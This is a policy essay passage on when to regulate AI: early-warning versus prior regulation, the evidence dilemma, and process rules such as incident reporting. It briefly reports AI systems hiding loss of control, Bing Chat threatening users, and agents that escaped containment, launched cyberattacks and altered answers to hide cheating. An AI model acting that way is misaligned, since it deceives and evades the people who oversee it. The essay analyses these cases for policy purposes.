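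| Cyberattacks | Minutes to months | Often the target, which may not know who was responsible | Damaged systems usually, leaked data rarely | Warnings and security rules |
| Fewer jobs for young workers | Years | Economists, who may disagree about the cause | Partly | Monitoring, then ordinary economic policy |
| Emotional dependence on AI companions | Months or years | Perhaps nobody outside the home | Often, if someone notices | Monitoring that developers must carry out |
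| Help with making biological weapons | Possibly no gap between warning and attack | Perhaps nobody before the attack | No | Prior regulation |
| Loss of control over an AI system | Unknown | Perhaps nobody, if the system hides it | Perhaps not | Prior regulation |

Early warning works best when the first signs of harm appear quickly and most of the damage comes later. A fast harm is easier to connect to its cause than a slow one such as asbestosis. But if the damage is complete within an hour, nobody can respond in time.

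Slow harms may leave plenty of time to respond, but people often disagree about whether they exist. Bengio and colleagues found no effect of AI on overall employment in the early evidence, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in jobs such as writing. Tens of millions of people now use AI companion apps, and a small share of them show signs of growing loneliness. A ban would be premature in both cases, but a government that collects no data now will have little evidence for deciding whether to regulate later.

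Biological weapons are the clearest case for acting first. In 2025, Anthropic and several other developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models could help someone make such weapons. Bengio and colleagues add that it is still unclear how much the difficulty of getting materials and equipment hinders would-be attackers, so the danger may be smaller than it looks from a model's answers alone.

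The way a company releases a model can matter as much as what the model can do. A company that runs the model on its own servers can watch for misuse, add safeguards or shut the model down. If it publishes the model's weights instead, anyone can keep a copy that the company can't recall and remove the safeguards more easily. The same weakness might therefore call for a quick repair if the model stays on the company's servers, but a rule before release if the weights will be published.

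Open weights help independent researchers find problems and are valuable to people who can't afford to build their own models. Banning all open-weight models would give up those benefits to prevent dangers that most of these models don't pose. Testing only the most capable ones before release would preserve more of the benefits and focus on the models where mistakes are hardest to correct.

### How much evidence to wait for

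Many people think governments are regulating AI before they understand it. When Governor Newsom vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had opposed the bill, writing that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence mean little, because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions".

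The investor Martin Casado argued, more practically, that regulators should establish the marginal risk of AI, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with ordinary computers, before they depart from existing rules. Marginal risk is the right quantity to measure because restricting a model achieves little if the model only repeats what a search engine would find. A rule based on the wrong danger also uses up money and political support that could have gone towards addressing a real one.

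*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes these views and argues that demanding strong evidence before any regulation makes the evidence harder to get. It argues that the existing evidence is biased towards harms that are easy to measure and that have happened before. Companies hold much of the rest. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other developers could not learn from the mistake.

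A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine successful flights before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think that record contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries deliberately exploited uncertainty, calling for further research long after there was good reason to act. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

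These examples show that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that everyone who makes one is doing so. People who warn of danger can also be biased, since safety researchers attract funding by finding dangers and developers can gain from warning about their own models. Whatever anyone's motives are, the best reason to doubt the existing evidence is that companies control so much of it.

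Casper and colleagues are also hard on an article from 2024 by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who wanted a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy". They call its proposed milestones too vague to guide anyone, and object that five of the authors had not listed their links to companies. (The article later added a general note that several authors had unlisted affiliations.)

The two sides are closer than this suggests. Bommasani's group has since made more specific proposals, most of them for producing evidence. Governments would encourage testing before release, require large companies to publish more about their safety practices, track harms after release, and protect outside researchers who probe models in good faith. The group still wants convincing evidence before governments impose the most restrictive measures, but it wants them to take these steps in the meantime.

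Casper and colleagues reach a similar position by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their AI systems, and process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a nutrition label requirement is process regulation. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce labels sooner, because labels provide the missing information.

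They say the burden of such process rules is "practically negligible" in some cases, such as registering a large model with the government. That is plausible for registration, but less so for some of their other proposals. An independent assessment of every frontier model takes time and skilled people, who are scarce. A small company would also find it harder than OpenAI to spare staff for the paperwork.

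Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may introduce measures that don't work and are hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The evidence is strong for harms from AI-generated media, but for some future dangers it comes mainly from theory, modelling and laboratory studies. Their report is meant to describe the evidence, so it does not recommend a policy.

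The report covers research published before December 2025. It said that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, meaning that nobody would have a clear way to regain control. Seven months later, the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, gave a more urgent account. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that AI agents had escaped their containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating.

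The incidents weaken the claim that worries about uncontrolled AI are purely hypothetical, but they do not settle the dispute. In the Hugging Face attack, people regained control and the damage was limited, so someone who wants proof of catastrophic harm can still say there is none. The incidents also support Casper and colleagues' position on process rules, because outsiders learned much of what they know about them from investigations that OpenAI could have refused.

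### An alarm system is also a rule

Some of the measures that would make early warning work are themselves prior regulation. A law that requires developers to keep logs, report incidents and protect employees who speak up applies before any harm occurs. Relying on warnings about AI therefore means either accepting some rules written in advance or depending on what developers choose to disclose.

Casper and colleagues recommend 15 measures, including whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Others, such as a register of frontier models and published plans for reducing risks, would help outsiders know what to look for. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States only one, a government institute for AI safety. California has since adopted some of the measures at state level through SB 53. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on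 Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points on which AI researchers agree, also favours more reporting by frontier developers.

These rules are lighter than licensing because they leave the developer free to decide what to build and sell. A regulator also needs to know much less to require a log of what a model did than to set a good safety standard, which depends on how dangerous the model is and which precautions work. The rules therefore suit a technology whose developers know far more about it than the government does.

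Such rules could be worth having under the cost comparison. Suppose reporting and record-keeping duties raise the cost of the alarm system from 1 to 3 but cut the response lag from five years to two. Relying on warnings then costs 7, compared with 11 without the duties and 9 under the heavier rules. With irreversible harm of 100 added, relying on warnings costs 27 even with the duties, so the heavier rules still cost much less.

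Requiring records matters partly because liability can discourage companies from keeping them. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that if an engineer describes a possible fault in an email, a victim's lawyer may later use it in court. A company that follows this advice will have fewer documents for an employee, auditor or journalist to find. If every developer has to document its risks, none can protect itself by writing nothing down. Casper and colleagues would also let courts compare a developer's records with those of its competitors, which would give judges some idea of what counts as reasonable care in a new industry. This would reduce the uncertainty that Kolstad and colleagues worried about.

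Developers may object that light rules lead to heavy ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators that heavier rules were necessary. This reply is slightly too simple, since legislators can also overreact to a single alarming report, but keeping them uninformed would not improve their decisions.

A developer could meet every one of these duties and still release a dangerous model, because reporting a risk does not oblige anyone to reduce it. A legislature could add a rule that a particular test result automatically delays the release. For a model with that result, the system would then work much like the approval process for a new drug.
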